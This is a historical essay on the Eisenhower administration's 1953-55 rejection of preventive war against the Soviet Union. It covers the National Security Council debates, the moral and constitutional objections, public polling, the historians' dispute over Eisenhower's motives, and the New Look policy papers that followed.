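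He saw only one general deterioration in the American position, the approach of atomic plenty. Action around the edges of the Soviet bloc would not prevent it. To stop the Soviet arsenal from growing, the United States would have to act against Russia itself.

Dulles developed the argument on 21 December, when the Council discussed NSC 5440, a draft of the new policy paper. According to the record of that meeting (National Security Council, 1954), he began with some sympathy for the Chiefs, since he had also called for a more dynamic policy during the 1952 election campaign, but he had found it hard to turn the slogan into actions. He said that preventive war was of course ruled out. Some people proposed instead to use the remaining years of superiority to change the Soviet system by force short of war. Dulles took this to mean overthrowing the communist governments of China and Eastern Europe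 and detaching those countries from Moscow.

He thought that trying to split the Soviet bloc would lead to general war. Even if the United States succeeded without one, the Soviet Union would still have its nuclear weapons and the factories to make more, so the central danger would remain. America's allies would never have gone along with the policy, and their alliance would almost certainly have broken up too.

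Dulles then considered an ultimatum, in which the United States would announce that it would go to war if the Soviets tried to take over another free country, such as Vietnam or Finland. He conceded that this could work, but it would also leave the Soviet arsenal intact and would be just as disastrous for the alliance. The territory at stake did not seem worth it to him, because few of the places the Soviets could still expand into would add much to their power, with the possible exception of the Middle East.

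This ultimatum differed from the one he had guessed at in November. A warning about Finland would have required Moscow only to leave Finland alone, which is much easier to do without humiliation than freeing Czechoslovakia, a country it controlled, in full view of its other satellites. The Finland warning resembled the line that Task Force B had wanted to draw in 1953. Dulles's objection that the arsenal would survive applies to both ultimatums, but his fear of war applies much more strongly to the demand over Czechoslovakia. Eisenhower separately objected to drawing lines because, he said, they gave the enemy the initiative to seize everything that fell short of them.

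Dulles offered no evidence at the meeting for his claim that detaching the satellites would mean general war, but the Council's Planning Board had supplied some in its draft of NSC 5440 (National Security Council, 1954). The planners ranked the security of the regime as the first Soviet aim and keeping Eastern Europe and China in the bloc as the second, well ahead of spreading communism. They thought Moscow would avoid starting a war for the next five years if the West stayed strong and determined. But they also thought the risk of war probably would not stop Moscow from using force against Western moves that it saw as an imminent threat to its security.

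The State Department wanted to add a warning that if Soviet leaders concluded the United States was bent on aggressive war, they might feel they had no choice but to start the war themselves, at a time of their own choosing. This was a serious problem for the middle course of threats and deadlines. A preventive strike would at least have caught some Soviet bombers on the ground, whereas months of threats would have put the Soviet air force on alert and given its commanders a reason to go first. The United States might have brought on an early war and lost the advantage of striking first.

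The Chiefs were not fully united. Ridgway had backed the November memoranda, but he also wanted the government to stop treating nuclear retaliation as its main deterrent and to keep larger conventional forces. By Watson's account, Ridgway shared much of Dulles's outlook. In a paper that month, Dulles called total war an incalculable disaster and proposed fighting any smaller war in a way that would not inevitably turn it into a nuclear one.

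### The argument from allies

Dulles saw the loss of allies as a political disaster, but it would also have directly weakened the United States militarily. The heaviest American attack depended on allied bases, which the Planning Board assumed would stay available. An ultimatum that drove the allies away would therefore have weakened the threat behind it. Moscow could also have foreseen this and played for time while the allies objected.

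The Joint Chiefs of Staff reasonably replied that waiting would lose the allies too. In their June memorandum they had already observed that the main allies were becoming readier to seek agreements on almost any terms, possibly because they feared Soviet atomic weapons. Those weapons were multiplying, so on this view the allies would be less willing to stand firm in 1958 than in 1954, whatever the United States did in the meantime. Radford cited the crisis in Indochina that spring, when the United States had in effect given Britain and France a veto over its actions.

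Wilson disagreed about Indochina. According to the National Security Council record, he said the British and Canadians had stayed out because they did not think it "smart" to join a war that French policy had made hopeless, not because they were timid. If he was right, the allies had refused a bad proposal, and their refusal was weak evidence of how they would behave when their own security was at stake.

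The Planning Board expected serious strains in the existing alliances but thought they would probably last. If correct, that estimate favours Dulles, because an ultimatum would very likely break the alliance soon, while delay would put it under growing strain. To answer this argument, the Chiefs needed to show that the allies would follow a firm American lead. They hoped so, and in June they had written of the need to bring the allies round to the American view. But they had also accepted that the United States might sometimes have to act without some of them, which suggests they were not counting on the allies to follow.

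### What the Council expected from time

If half measures were useless and war was ruled out, the United States had to live with the growing Soviet arsenal. Dulles thought there was some reason for hope. Nationalism might grow in the satellites, and history suggested that China would become more independent of Moscow. Power might eventually be spread so widely that no single person could commit the whole bloc to war. The Soviet Union would then be less dangerous, because it would have to consider its partners before acting suddenly.

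But Dulles had just dismissed breaking up the bloc by force because it would leave Soviet nuclear weapons intact, and a gradual loosening would leave them intact too. His position was inconsistent, since if a divided bloc is safer when it divides by itself, it should also be somewhat safer when outside pressure divides it. He could still prefer the gradual route because it carried less risk of war and did not alienate the allies.

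Timing was also a problem, because by the planners' estimates the danger would arrive before the Soviet bloc weakened. They expected the Soviet Union to be able to strike a crippling blow at the United States within about five years. In the same draft, they thought that Moscow's hold on Eastern Europe was unlikely to be seriously shaken over the next few years and that its tie with China would probably remain strong. According to Watson, the Chiefs believed that efforts to encourage favourable changes inside the bloc would achieve nothing without the prompt action they had asked for.

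Wilson was more confident. In November he wanted to put off another world war long enough for the "seeds of decay" in communism to take effect. In December he told the Council that the United States could do little from outside to destroy communism, but that communism would ultimately destroy itself. Wilson, who had run General Motors, drew on his dealings with trade unions to argue that the United States could no more bully the Soviet Union than a company could bully a big union. He also doubted that military strength was the answer, saying that events would have turned out no differently even if the country had been twice as strong for the past two years.

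Treasury Secretary Humphrey's case for coexistence did not depend on the Soviet system changing. He said that preventive war was obviously out, and so was aggressive rollback, which would lose the allies and was not worth the risk. In his view, the United States would have to learn to coexist, as other nations had for centuries, through a balance of power so even that neither side would dare to "jump" the other. Dulles expected the Soviet bloc to loosen eventually, and mutual fear could keep the peace until then. The Planning Board also thought mutual deterrence was likely, though it warned that war could come through miscalculation or a Soviet technical breakthrough.

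The Council and the Chiefs differed over *p*, the chance of a later war. Radford thought that atomic plenty would free Moscow to start a general war. The planners thought Moscow almost certainly would not start one unless it believed it could destroy or neutralise American bombers before they could retaliate. They did expect more local expansion under cover of the nuclear balance. Dulles added that Soviet leaders, unlike Hitler, had historically been cautious and preferred subversion to open attack. If the planners and Dulles were right, the case for hurrying was much weaker than Radford claimed, and money spent on protecting the bombers would do more good than an ultimatum.

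### Eisenhower's warning about retreat

Humphrey argued that if the United States was not going to push communism back, it should withdraw from places it did not intend to defend. Eisenhower would not accept this conclusion. Humphrey wanted to give up on Indochina and have the Chinese Nationalists leave Quemoy, an island just off the mainland coast. He doubted that America should fight anywhere on the Asian continent, and said it would have to choose between defending Iran and India.

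Eisenhower replied that India had 350 million people, including many potential soldiers. He said that if South Asia went communist, the Middle East would almost certainly follow, and that would invite general war. When Humphrey insisted that the country could not defend everyone, Eisenhower told him that he was in effect calling for a situation that would require preventive war. Humphrey answered that he was not promising to outlaw war forever, but that his policy offered a chance of peace for many years.

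Eisenhower seems to have meant that a long retreat could leave the United States so weak relative to the Soviet bloc that it would have to fight before things got even worse. He said that each Soviet gain made the next one come faster. This is the logic of preventive war, and he was using it to argue for economic and military aid to India. Four months after telling reporters that preventive war was an impossibility, he could still imagine conditions that would make it necessary. He may only have been pushing Humphrey's argument to an unwelcome conclusion, as he had done with other advisers. Either way, he treated preventive war as something sensible policy should keep the country from ever needing.

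Eisenhower was less persuasive in claiming that losing India would lead to losing Middle Eastern oil. He gave no reason for thinking so, and because Humphrey wanted to strengthen the Middle East, the first loss would not automatically have led to the second.

### Did Dulles refute the middle course?

Dulles showed that pressure on China or Eastern Europe could not stop the Soviet Union from making bombs. Anyone whose only aim was to prevent atomic plenty had to attack the Soviet Union, reach an agreement with it, or give up. But the Chiefs could have replied that their aim was wider. In June they had asked the United States to press its "just demands" while it was still ahead. They listed actions that would be signs of a changed Soviet attitude, including freeing the satellites, withdrawing Soviet forces to Soviet borders, and letting people travel through the Iron Curtain. A Soviet Union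 that had done all this would still have had nuclear weapons, but its army would have been hundreds of miles further from the Rhine and its government would have had fewer reasons to quarrel with the West.

The Chiefs might even have found a way to limit the Soviet arsenal. The June memorandum made "an open world" a condition of any effective arms control, because inspectors could not work behind the Iron Curtain. The Chiefs could have proposed using American superiority to open the Soviet Union, then negotiating limits on weapons under inspection. The Planning Board accepted that a mutual agreement could stop the arsenal's growth, so this proposal would have answered Dulles on his own terms.

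Whether such a demand makes sense depends on the odds that Moscow gives way. Suppose the United States makes a demand and goes to war if Moscow refuses. Let *y* be the chance that Moscow gives way, and *v* the chance of a later war once it has done so. The expected cost of making the demand is

***y* × *v* × C-later + (1 − *y*) × (C-now + *r* × C-later).**

In the earlier invented example, a later war caused losses of 100 units, and the expected loss was 40 from waiting and 60 from striking. Suppose Soviet concessions would cut the chance of a later war from 40 per cent to 20. The expected loss from making the demand is then 20 if Moscow gives way and 60 if it refuses and the United States strikes, so the demand is better than waiting if Moscow is more likely than not to give way. An ultimatum can therefore be worthwhile when a preventive war is not, and Dulles was wrong if he thought that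 the middle course always amounts to either war or waiting.

His point about the arsenal still matters a great deal because it affects *v*. If most of the danger comes from the weapons themselves, concessions over Czechoslovakia might lower the chance of war only to 35 per cent. Moscow would then have to give way more than four times out of five for the demand to be worthwhile. If the concessions made no difference to the chance of war, the demand could never be better than waiting.

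There were good reasons to think that *y* was low and *v* was high. The Chiefs' demands threatened the two things the Soviet leaders were thought to value most, their own security and their hold on the bloc. Any concession would also have faced the commitment problem, since Moscow could have gone back on it after atomic plenty. The Chiefs had more reason than anyone to see this, since they had written in their own memorandum that the Soviets would not faithfully observe any future agreement without a basic change of attitude.

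The Chiefs could point to cases in which pressure had worked. In a June memorandum, they had cited Greece and Iran as places where communists had given up territory under force or the threat of it. But neither was as important to Moscow as Czechoslovakia or East Germany. The Chiefs also noted in the memorandum that the Soviets had made their great gains while the United States had first an atomic monopoly and then a large lead. They took this as a warning of how much worse things would become after the lead had gone, but it is at least as good evidence that the lead had given the United States little power to coerce Moscow. They could have replied that the country had never really tried to use its lead that way, which was true enough, but then they were asking the Council to risk a general war on an untested method.

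So the Council was probably right to choose the middle course, though nobody at either meeting estimated the odds on which that judgement depended. The Chiefs also had little chance to answer Dulles's argument. Radford was absent on 21 December, when Dulles gave it in full, and General Twining, who sat in for him, said he had nothing in particular to add to the Chiefs' written comments. In those comments the Chiefs complained that the draft lacked urgency and underrated the risk of Soviet aggression, but Watson's summary of them contains no plan. Eisenhower remarked that the discussion had gone round in a circle, and two weeks later the Council adopted a revised paper that still rejected preventive war.

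An advocate of preventive war could have agreed with nearly everything Dulles said about half measures and concluded that the United States should attack Russia, because the arsenal was intolerable and only action against Russia itself would stop it. Dulles avoided that conclusion because he had already ruled out preventive war, and Humphrey had called it obviously out. The National Security Council planners wrote in the draft that starting a large-scale military action for this purpose was "not an acceptable course" for the United States or its major allies. They did not explain why in that paragraph, and nobody asked them in the records of the two meetings.

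## Were the objections moral, strategic or constitutional?

At a press conference on 11 August 1954, four months before the Council's December debate, Ray Scherer of NBC told Eisenhower that more and more people, some of them "in high places", were suggesting a preventive war with the communist world (Eisenhower 1954, *The President's News Conference*). Eisenhower replied that preventive war, if the words meant anything, was "some sort of quick police action" to avoid a cataclysm later. With nuclear weapons, he said, the action itself would leave several cities in ruins and many thousands of people dead or mangled: "That isn't preventive war; that is war." He said preventive war was now impossible and that he wouldn't even listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

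Eisenhower's argument is partly about wording, and an advocate of striking could accept it and still say that several ruined cities now are better than a hundred later. Eisenhower also didn't say whose cities he meant. If he meant American ones, his objection was about retaliation and would no longer apply if a strike could destroy every Soviet bomb. If he meant Soviet ones, the objection is closer to a moral one. He probably had American cities at least partly in mind, since he was explaining why the action could not be quick and do little damage.

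His last claim was untrue. About seven weeks earlier, he had asked the Council himself whether the country should get ready to fight.

Chalmers Roberts of the Washington Post noticed that Eisenhower had given only military reasons against preventive war, and asked if he had any others. Eisenhower answered with a story he remembered from Conan Doyle's novel *The White Company*, about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that the church had thrown him out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower said there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else", but the idea was so unthinkable in present conditions that he saw no use in going further.

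Historians still disagree about Eisenhower's reasons because one of them may have been enough to settle the matter, in which case the decision doesn't show whether any of the others would have been enough without it. To find out whether his moral objections would have held him back, we need to look at what he said when the military objection was weaker.

### Eisenhower before the presidency

The Eisenhower Library reproduces two earlier statements by Eisenhower. In June 1947, when the Soviets had no atomic bomb, he told the graduating class at West Point that seeking or advising the deliberate provocation of war was "a black crime against all men". On 19 October 1950, about seven weeks after Truman's broadcast against preventive war, he spoke at the Carnegie Institute in Pittsburgh. He admitted that his hatred of war might blind him to the other side's arguments, but said that there was "no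 such thing as a preventive war", that nobody had explained how war prevents war, and that war creates the conditions that lead to more of it.

The Pittsburgh remark sounds like the press conference, but the reasoning is different. In 1950 Eisenhower objected that one war breeds another. In the calculation, this means *r*, the chance of a later war after a strike, stays high. His objection applies even if no bomb falls on an American city, and he made it well before the Soviets could have devastated the United States in reply.

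This is good evidence that he had more than one reason, though in 1950 he was a private citizen with no decision to make. He also allowed an exception in the West Point speech, saying that for Americans "only threat to our way of life justifies resort to conflict". His memorandum of September 1953 described such a threat, an arms race that might end in dictatorship. He could therefore consider starting a war without giving up the principle he had taught the cadets.

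### The moral argument, for and against

Dulles stated the moral objection more plainly than Eisenhower did. In a passage that Silverstone quotes, Dulles wrote that no man should "arrogate to himself the power" to decide that mankind would benefit from killing tens of millions of people. He objected that nobody could predict such a benefit reliably enough, or had the right to act on the prediction. Neither objection depends on the Soviets' ability to retaliate.

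Dulles's own policy makes this harder to accept at face value. He relied on the threat of nuclear retaliation, and a President who carried out that threat would also be deciding to kill tens of millions of people. Dulles could have answered that retaliation responds to an actual attack, while a preventive war responds to a predicted one. The difference is real, but most of the people killed would be equally innocent in both cases.

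Among the Joint Chiefs, whose own Advance Study Group had proposed considering a deliberate war, General Ridgway objected on moral grounds. He called starting a preventive war "utter moral bankruptcy", an objection that applied however well the strike was planned. His position also served the Army's interests. Letcher (2021), in *The Revolt of the Generals*, describes how the New Look cost the Army money because it was the largest and least nuclear service, while its leaders wanted to prepare for limited wars. A short nuclear war run by the Air Force would have left the Army with even less to do, apart from occupation. But Ridgway could have defended his budget without a moral argument, and in March 1954 he had also pressed the Council about the suffering that would follow a victory.

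The nuclear strategist Bernard Brodie later gave the fullest version of the argument, in a 1959 book that Silverstone quotes at length. He wrote that leaving morality out leads to absurd conclusions, such as that one American's freedom from fear outweighs any number of foreign lives. Preventive war, in his view, meant the "unprovoked slaughter" of millions, based on an assumption about American safety that nobody could prove. He also thought it showed a lack of imagination to suppose that Americans could consent to this and then go back to pursuing happiness without guilt.

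Brodie's first point bears on the earlier figures, in which giving weight to foreign lives made a strike much harder to justify but did not rule it out for someone who was sure war was coming. To answer that person, Brodie needed his second point, that nobody could be sure. He wrote five years after the decision, so his book shows how good the moral case was but not whether it influenced anyone in 1954.

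In the 1940s, James Burnham called a first strike morally obligatory, but only if there was good reason to believe that a sudden, massive blow would save many lives, cause less destruction and social collapse, and give a better chance of a workable world order. He could not see why a war that was coming anyway would be morally better for being "longer, more cruel and costly and bloody".

Burnham was right that refusing to act is also a choice and can have victims. Dulles's question about who has the right to decide also applies to a President who waits, since he too is risking millions of lives. But the two choices are not equal, because a strike would certainly kill people to save others who might never have been in danger.

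Burnham's conditions were also harder to meet than he implied. Eisenhower and Ridgway both doubted that anything workable could follow such a war. The condition that the strike save lives also depends on whose lives are meant. Silverstone prints the words "in the United States" in brackets, as an editor's addition. With those words the condition is fairly easy to satisfy, but without them Burnham would have had to show that the strike would save more people than it killed in the Soviet bloc.

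### Congress and surprise

The Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. A President can respond to an attack at once and explain himself afterwards, but in a preventive war there is no attack to respond to. According to Silverstone, who relies here on the historian John Lewis Gaddis, Eisenhower knew it would be virtually impossible for Congress to meet, debate and vote on such a war in secret. A public debate would have let the Soviets disperse their bombers or attack first. The United States would have lost the benefit of choosing the date, and C-now, the harm from striking, would have risen sharply.

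Others shared this view. Henry Kissinger, then a young academic, wrote in 1955 that preventive war had "an air of unreality" because it was so contrary to the sense of the country and to constitutional limits. Kennan argued in 1977 that preventive war would require secrecy, flexibility and speed, which a government of separated powers could not manage.

The two objections are that a President who struck without Congress would be breaking the law, and that a President who went to Congress first would lose surprise. The second would not constrain a President willing to break the law.

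A crisis over China shows how seriously Eisenhower took the first. In early September 1954 Chinese communist guns bombarded Nationalist-held Quemoy. The Council discussed it in Denver on 12 September, a month after the press conference. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 214th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1954), Radford said that the United States could not defend Quemoy without attacking the mainland. He believed that it should attack Chinese airfields as soon as it knew the Chinese were about to launch an air attack on the island.

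Eisenhower replied that this would be war and would need authorisation from Congress, without which there would be "logical grounds for impeachment". He added that the government must act constitutionally in whatever it did.

Radford described a pre-emptive strike, limited in purpose and aimed at a country with no atomic weapons. If Eisenhower thought he could lose his office over even this, he could hardly have believed he could start a general war with the Soviet Union on his own authority. But nobody at Denver talked about losing surprise, so while the record supports the legal objection, we have to rely on Gaddis for the argument about secrecy.

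Eisenhower's worries at Denver were political as well as legal. He did not believe he could persuade the American people to go to war at that time. The West Coast might agree, he said, but letters from farm areas kept telling him not to send "our boys" to fight. Dulles said that if the government acted without Congress, it would have nobody in the United States on its side. In *Memorandum Prepared by the Secretary of State*, which he wrote for the meeting, Dulles expected that a commitment to defend the islands would alienate world opinion, partly because the United States would probably be the first to use atomic weapons. He thought Congress would probably respond to an all-out appeal to stop further communist gains in the area, but was less likely to do so during the autumn election campaign.

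So Congress might have approved a war with China, but Dulles still didn't want the Council to assume it would. At another meeting on China policy, Gleason recorded him saying that it was wrong to decide in advance on bold actions that the executive could not take without going to Congress. The policy at the time called for force where "necessary and advantageous", and Dulles wanted to add "lawful".

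A determined President could have looked for a way around Congress. Truman had sent troops to Korea without a declaration of war, and Eisenhower remarked at Denver that Truman had acted on a United Nations directive. Eisenhower thought a similar directive might let him defend the islands without a vote in Congress. That would not have worked for an attack on the Soviet Union, which could have vetoed the directive in the Security Council. Karl Compton's board had suggested a more promising method in 1947, a law passed in advance that redefined aggression and required the President to act when certain signs appeared. Congress would have debated the law in public while the date of the attack stayed secret. But Moscow would have learned from the debate to expect an attack and keep its bombers ready.

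The constitutional objection was therefore a serious obstacle for a President who intended to obey the law, as Eisenhower seemed to. He stated that intention in a closed meeting, where he had no voters to impress, to advisers who mostly wanted to act.

### What the polls can show

About two weeks after the press conference, Gallup asked Americans whether they agreed with people who wanted to go to war with Russia at once, before the United States lost its lead in atomic and hydrogen bombs. According to the results Silverstone collected, 76 per cent disagreed, 13 per cent agreed and 11 per cent had no opinion. In July 1950, when American troops were already fighting in Korea, 79 per cent had opposed declaring war on the Soviet Union and 15 per cent had favoured it.

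In October 1954, 64 per cent of Americans said that a major war was bound to come sooner or later, and only 23 per cent thought that the West could go on living more or less peacefully with the Russians. If opinion did not change much between August and October, at least 40 per cent must have expected a major war but opposed starting one. The same expectation had led Russell and Burnham to favour striking first.

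Gallup did not ask people for their reasons, so the poll does not show whether they objected on moral grounds. Some may have thought a first strike immoral. Others may have feared Soviet bombs, preferred a later war to an immediate one, or agreed with a popular President who had just called the idea impossible. Most people did not object to the weapons themselves, since in April 1954, 71 per cent wanted hydrogen bomb tests to continue.

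Later surveys suggest that people may reject preventive war in general but accept it in a particular case. *The Ethical Limits to Preventive War* (Silverstone, 2005) reports a national survey from November 2003 in which 76 per cent agreed that the United States should not attack countries that posed no imminent threat. When the question named Iran and a suspected nuclear weapons programme, 47 per cent supported using force and 43 per cent opposed it. This is less of a problem for the 1954 poll, because Gallup had named the enemy, the weapons and the shrinking time in which to act, and large numbers still said no. But the enemy in 1954 could retaliate with atomic bombs, so the contrast with Iran may reflect fear at least as much as principle.

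A President who asked Congress to declare war in the autumn of 1954, weeks before an election, would have been asking its members to support something that voters in the poll opposed by nearly six to one.

### The historians' dispute

Schweller (1992) argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* that no democracy had ever started a preventive war. As Silverstone summarises the theory, voters dislike bearing the burdens of a war that nobody has forced on them, and they are repelled by unprovoked killing. Even if the pattern is real, it can't establish why Eisenhower refused, because a dictator facing the same Soviet bombs might have held back too.

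Silverstone's 2003 paper argues that Truman rejected preventive war on moral grounds, at least in 1950, but that Eisenhower rejected it for practical reasons: the Soviets could retaliate, nobody knew what to do with the world after such a victory, and Congress could not vote for war in secret. Much of the private record supports this view. Eisenhower wrote that starting a war might be a duty, and in June 1954 he dismissed the morality of using atomic weapons as irrelevant to the question before the Council.

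But Silverstone leaves out evidence on the other side. He quotes Eisenhower's first answer at the press conference but not the second, in which Eisenhower said he had moral reasons as well. He also writes that Eisenhower never showed any "reflexive normative distaste" for preventive war. That is hard to reconcile with Eisenhower telling an audience in Pittsburgh that hatred of war might be blinding him. And two of the three practical reasons are partly moral. What to do with a continent of starving people is a moral question as well as an administrative one, and wanting to act lawfully is a matter of principle as well as convenience.

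Other historians give morality a larger part. According to Silverstone's survey of the main studies, George Quester's *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000) firmly credits American democratic norms. Trachtenberg concludes that moral opposition and practical difficulty both mattered, as do Russell Buhite and William Christopher Hamel in a 1990 article. Silverstone attributes the same view to General Twining, who sat in for Radford at the December meeting and later wrote a book on strategy. Quester's explanation is most plausible for the years before 1949, when the Soviets had no bombs to retaliate with, although even then the shortage of American bombs could also explain the restraint. By 1954 the danger of retaliation might have been enough to stop even a President with no moral objections.

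Silverstone found in 2003 that the moral objection was neither dominant nor stable, but he later moved towards Quester's view. *Preventive War and American Democracy* (Silverstone 2007) covers the subject from the first Soviet bombs to the invasion of Iraq, with a chapter on Eisenhower. According to the publisher's description, an "anti-preventive war norm" had "a decisive restraining effect" in the early Cold War and had vanished by the early 1990s. The Carnegie Council's announcement of the book (2007) likewise calls the norm "once unassailable".

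The change may be smaller than it sounds, because a norm can restrain a country even if its President does not share it. If voters, members of Congress and allied governments all think that an unprovoked attack is wrong, their moral belief is a practical obstacle for a President who disagrees.

This fits what Eisenhower and Dulles said in private at Denver. China could not bomb American cities, so the strongest military objection to war with the Soviet Union applied much less to a war over Quemoy, although Moscow might have helped its ally. If Eisenhower had strong moral objections of his own to striking first, this was a natural time to mention them. Instead he talked about impeachment, his mail and the British. He said that if there had to be a general war, he would rather fight Russia than China, because he would "want to go to the head of the snake". He also said he opposed fighting with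 restrictions, as the country had in Korea. Dulles brought up morality, but as other people's opinion. He hoped that going to the United Nations first would save the United States from fighting alone under "the moral condemnation of the world".

Politicians usually sound more principled in public than in private. Truman may have done so in his broadcast, but Eisenhower did not at his press conference. A reporter invited him to condemn preventive war as immoral, which would have lost him no support because the public opposed it, and he said that he had moral reasons but would not go into them. He may have thought them too obvious to state. He may also have preferred an argument that would persuade people who did not share his morals, including the officers who were still bringing him plans. He probably thought preventive war was wrong, as he had said in 1947 and 1950, but not in every circumstance.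 Retaliation, the law and the allies were reason enough to refuse, so he did not have to decide how far his moral objection went.

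## What policy took its place, and what did it still allow?

Instead of preventive war, Eisenhower chose a policy that the country could keep up for decades. The United States would deter a Soviet attack with nuclear weapons, hold defence spending to what the economy could bear, and wait for Soviet behaviour to change. From January 1955 the Council's basic policy papers explicitly rejected preventive war. But they still allowed the United States to use nuclear weapons first in a war that someone else began, and they left open whether it could strike an enemy who seemed about to attack.

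### How the rejection entered the text

In June 1953, long before the Council's debates of late 1954, Eisenhower approved NSC 153/1, which summarised the policies he had inherited from Truman. The text, which Lay (1953) circulated in *Report to the National Security Council by the Executive Secretary*, described a build-up of Western strength and added that this policy "rejects both preventive war and isolation". So when Eisenhower wrote to Dulles that September that duty might require starting a war, he was questioning a policy he had approved three months earlier.

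NSC 162/2 replaced that paper on 30 October 1953, and its policy conclusions (National Security Council, 1953) contain no such clause. For the next fourteen months, while the Advance Study Group and Project Control were making their proposals, the main statement of American policy did not explicitly rule out preventive war. This was probably an accident of drafting. The planners expected a stalemate once both sides had plenty of atomic weapons, and nothing in their conclusions pointed towards starting a war. They also thought the United States could not detach any major satellite from the Soviet bloc "except by Soviet acquiescence or by war", and that doing so would not decisively weaken the Soviet military. Dulles used much the same argument against the Chiefs a year later.

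An earlier draft of the policy included a disputed paragraph under which the United States would not initiate aggressive actions involving force against Soviet-bloc territory. Allen Dulles, Wilson, the Joint Chiefs and Harold Stassen, who ran foreign aid, wanted it removed. According to the National Security Council (1953) record of 7 October, Eisenhower said he would also prefer to remove it, because any proposal to use such force, openly or covertly, would need a Council decision first, and the Council deleted it.

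Eisenhower's reason for the deletion suggests that he wanted to judge each proposal separately, since a flat ban would have covered small secret operations as well as invasions. That purpose is narrower than keeping war in reserve, which the timing, a month after the September memorandum, could suggest. The deletion still meant that restraint depended on the Council's future decisions instead of a written rule.

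The best-known rejection of preventive war comes from NSC 5440, a "tentative draft" that the National Security Council received for preliminary discussion on 21 December 1954, though some accounts treat it as adopted policy. NSC 5440 proposed that the United States and its allies "reject the concept of preventive war or acts intended to provoke war". The phrase "acts intended to provoke war" covered the Advance Study Group's idea of deliberately bringing on a war, but not the Chiefs' bolder measures, because an act can risk war without being intended to cause it.

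Eisenhower approved the adopted version, NSC 5501, on 7 January 1955. Condit (1998), in the official history *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1955-1956*, paraphrases it as holding that preventive war was an unacceptable way for the United States and its allies to stop the growth of Soviet nuclear capabilities. The draft's broader sentence probably survived too, because it reappears word for word in NSC 5906/1, the National Security Council paper of August 1959. The Council normally revised the basic policy once a year, so the sentence may well have been in the papers in between.

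| Paper | Status | Position on preventive war |
|---|---|---|
| NSC 153/1, June 1953 | Approved | Rejected in one clause, together with isolation |
| NSC 162/2, October 1953 | Approved | No explicit rejection in the policy conclusions |
| NSC 5440, December 1954 | Tentative draft | Rejected, together with acts intended to provoke war |
| NSC 5501, January 1955 | Approved | Unacceptable as a way to stop Soviet nuclear growth |
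| NSC 5906/1, August 1959 | Approved | Rejected in the same words as the 1954 draft |

NSC 5501 also put less weight on acting before a deadline. According to Condit, the Chiefs wanted its main objective to be one they had taken from NSC 162/2, which was to create the right conditions for negotiating with Moscow before atomic plenty. They complained that the policy relied mainly on persuading the communist governments to change. The Council still wanted its programmes to go ahead urgently, before Soviet nuclear power had greatly increased.

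### How the New Look was supposed to last

The argument over money on 7 October 1953 was also about how long the Soviet threat would last. Treasury Secretary Humphrey said the government could either pick a future date of danger and rearm as fast as possible to meet it, as Truman had done, or prepare for a threat that would last many years. If it expected a Soviet attack within a year, or thought it might have to attack the Soviet Union itself, it should spend more. If the contest was going to be long, it should spend less. He said the country could bear a heavy burden for five years but not for twenty.

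Eisenhower agreed, and repeated his September warning that an endless effort would require lasting controls. He said the United States could beat the whole world if it adopted Hitler's system. Dulles objected that nobody had told the Council what an adequate defence would cost, and said he would not throw away the common defence to balance the budget (the federal deficit had been $9.4 billion in fiscal 1953). They settled on wording that required the government to meet the threat without seriously weakening the economy or undermining the country's values.

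When the Council adopted NSC 162/2, it noted that the policy set no fixed date for readiness to fight. Eisenhower said the same publicly in a letter to Wilson on 5 January 1955, which Condit summarises. He wrote that there was "no single critical danger date" and that the country should use science and technology to limit the number of men it needed. He had recently decided to reduce the armed forces to 2,815,000 by mid-1956.

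This answered the advocates of preventive war, whose case depended on there being a date after which it would be too late to act. Eisenhower did not deny that the United States was becoming more vulnerable, but his planners thought it could still do equal or greater damage in return even after the Soviets became able to cripple it. They hoped for "a prolonged period of armed truce" and eventually a peaceful settlement. Over time, they thought, Soviet leaders might lose their revolutionary zeal, or face managers with interests of their own and a public that wanted more consumer goods.

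Allies were to supply bomber bases and most of the ground troops for smaller wars. NSC 162/2 stated that the United States could not meet its defence needs without allies, "even at exorbitant cost". In return, American nuclear weapons protected the allies, whose own forces could not have kept a full-scale Soviet attack from overrunning Western Europe.

The weakest part of the plan was the threat of nuclear war over anything smaller than an attack on the United States or its main allies. The planners wrote at the outset that this threat would become less useful against local aggression as general war became more destructive for both sides. By the time of NSC 5440, they wanted mobile forces that could fight small wars, so that the United States would never have to choose between doing nothing and risking nuclear devastation. General Ridgway argued in June 1955, just before he retired, that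 American forces were too small and badly proportioned to meet these commitments. Eisenhower gave priority to nuclear retaliation and the defence of North America.

The policy also depended on American bombers surviving a surprise attack. NSC 162/2 ends by stating that its conclusions were valid only as long as a surprise Soviet attack could not neutralise the American ability to retaliate. If it could, the Soviets might be tempted to attack first, and the United States would have a strong reason to attack before they did.

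### Atoms for Peace and Open Skies

Eisenhower also made two public offers to reduce the danger. In his "Atoms for Peace" speech at the United Nations on 8 December 1953, he proposed that governments contribute uranium and other nuclear material to an international agency for use in medicine, farming and electric power. The agency was founded in 1957 as the International Atomic Energy Agency.

Equal contributions under Atoms for Peace would have taken a larger share of the Soviet stockpile than of the American one. On the 1953 figures, if each side had given up enough material for 20 bombs, the United States would have lost less than 2 per cent of its stockpile and the Soviet Union about 17 per cent. The proposal was therefore a way to slow the approach of atomic plenty by agreement, though only modest contributions were ever likely. It was also good propaganda. In NSC 5440, planners cited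 it as the kind of proposal that would embarrass Moscow and appeal to ordinary people in the Soviet bloc as well as the West.

At the Geneva summit in July 1955, Eisenhower proposed what became known as "Open Skies". The United States and the Soviet Union would exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. Each side could then see whether the other was preparing a surprise attack. The Soviet leaders refused, and Khrushchev treated the idea as spying.

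Open Skies would have eased the fear that did most to make a first strike attractive, but its photographs would also have helped an attacker. LeMay's crews had little reliable information about Soviet targets, and the photographs would have shown them airfields they had failed to find. American ignorance partly protected the Soviet Union, which was the weaker nuclear power. The Soviet refusal of Open Skies is therefore poor evidence that the Soviet Union was planning an attack, since a government that feared an American attack had just as much reason to refuse.

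From July 1956, the CIA's U-2 aircraft photographed the Soviet Union from high altitude without its permission. The flights broke no rule against preventive war, and they made American intelligence estimates more accurate. But they were hard to reconcile with the Council's later instruction to show "by word and conduct" that the United States did not intend to provoke a war, because Soviet radar operators could not reliably tell a reconnaissance plane from the first aircraft of an attack.

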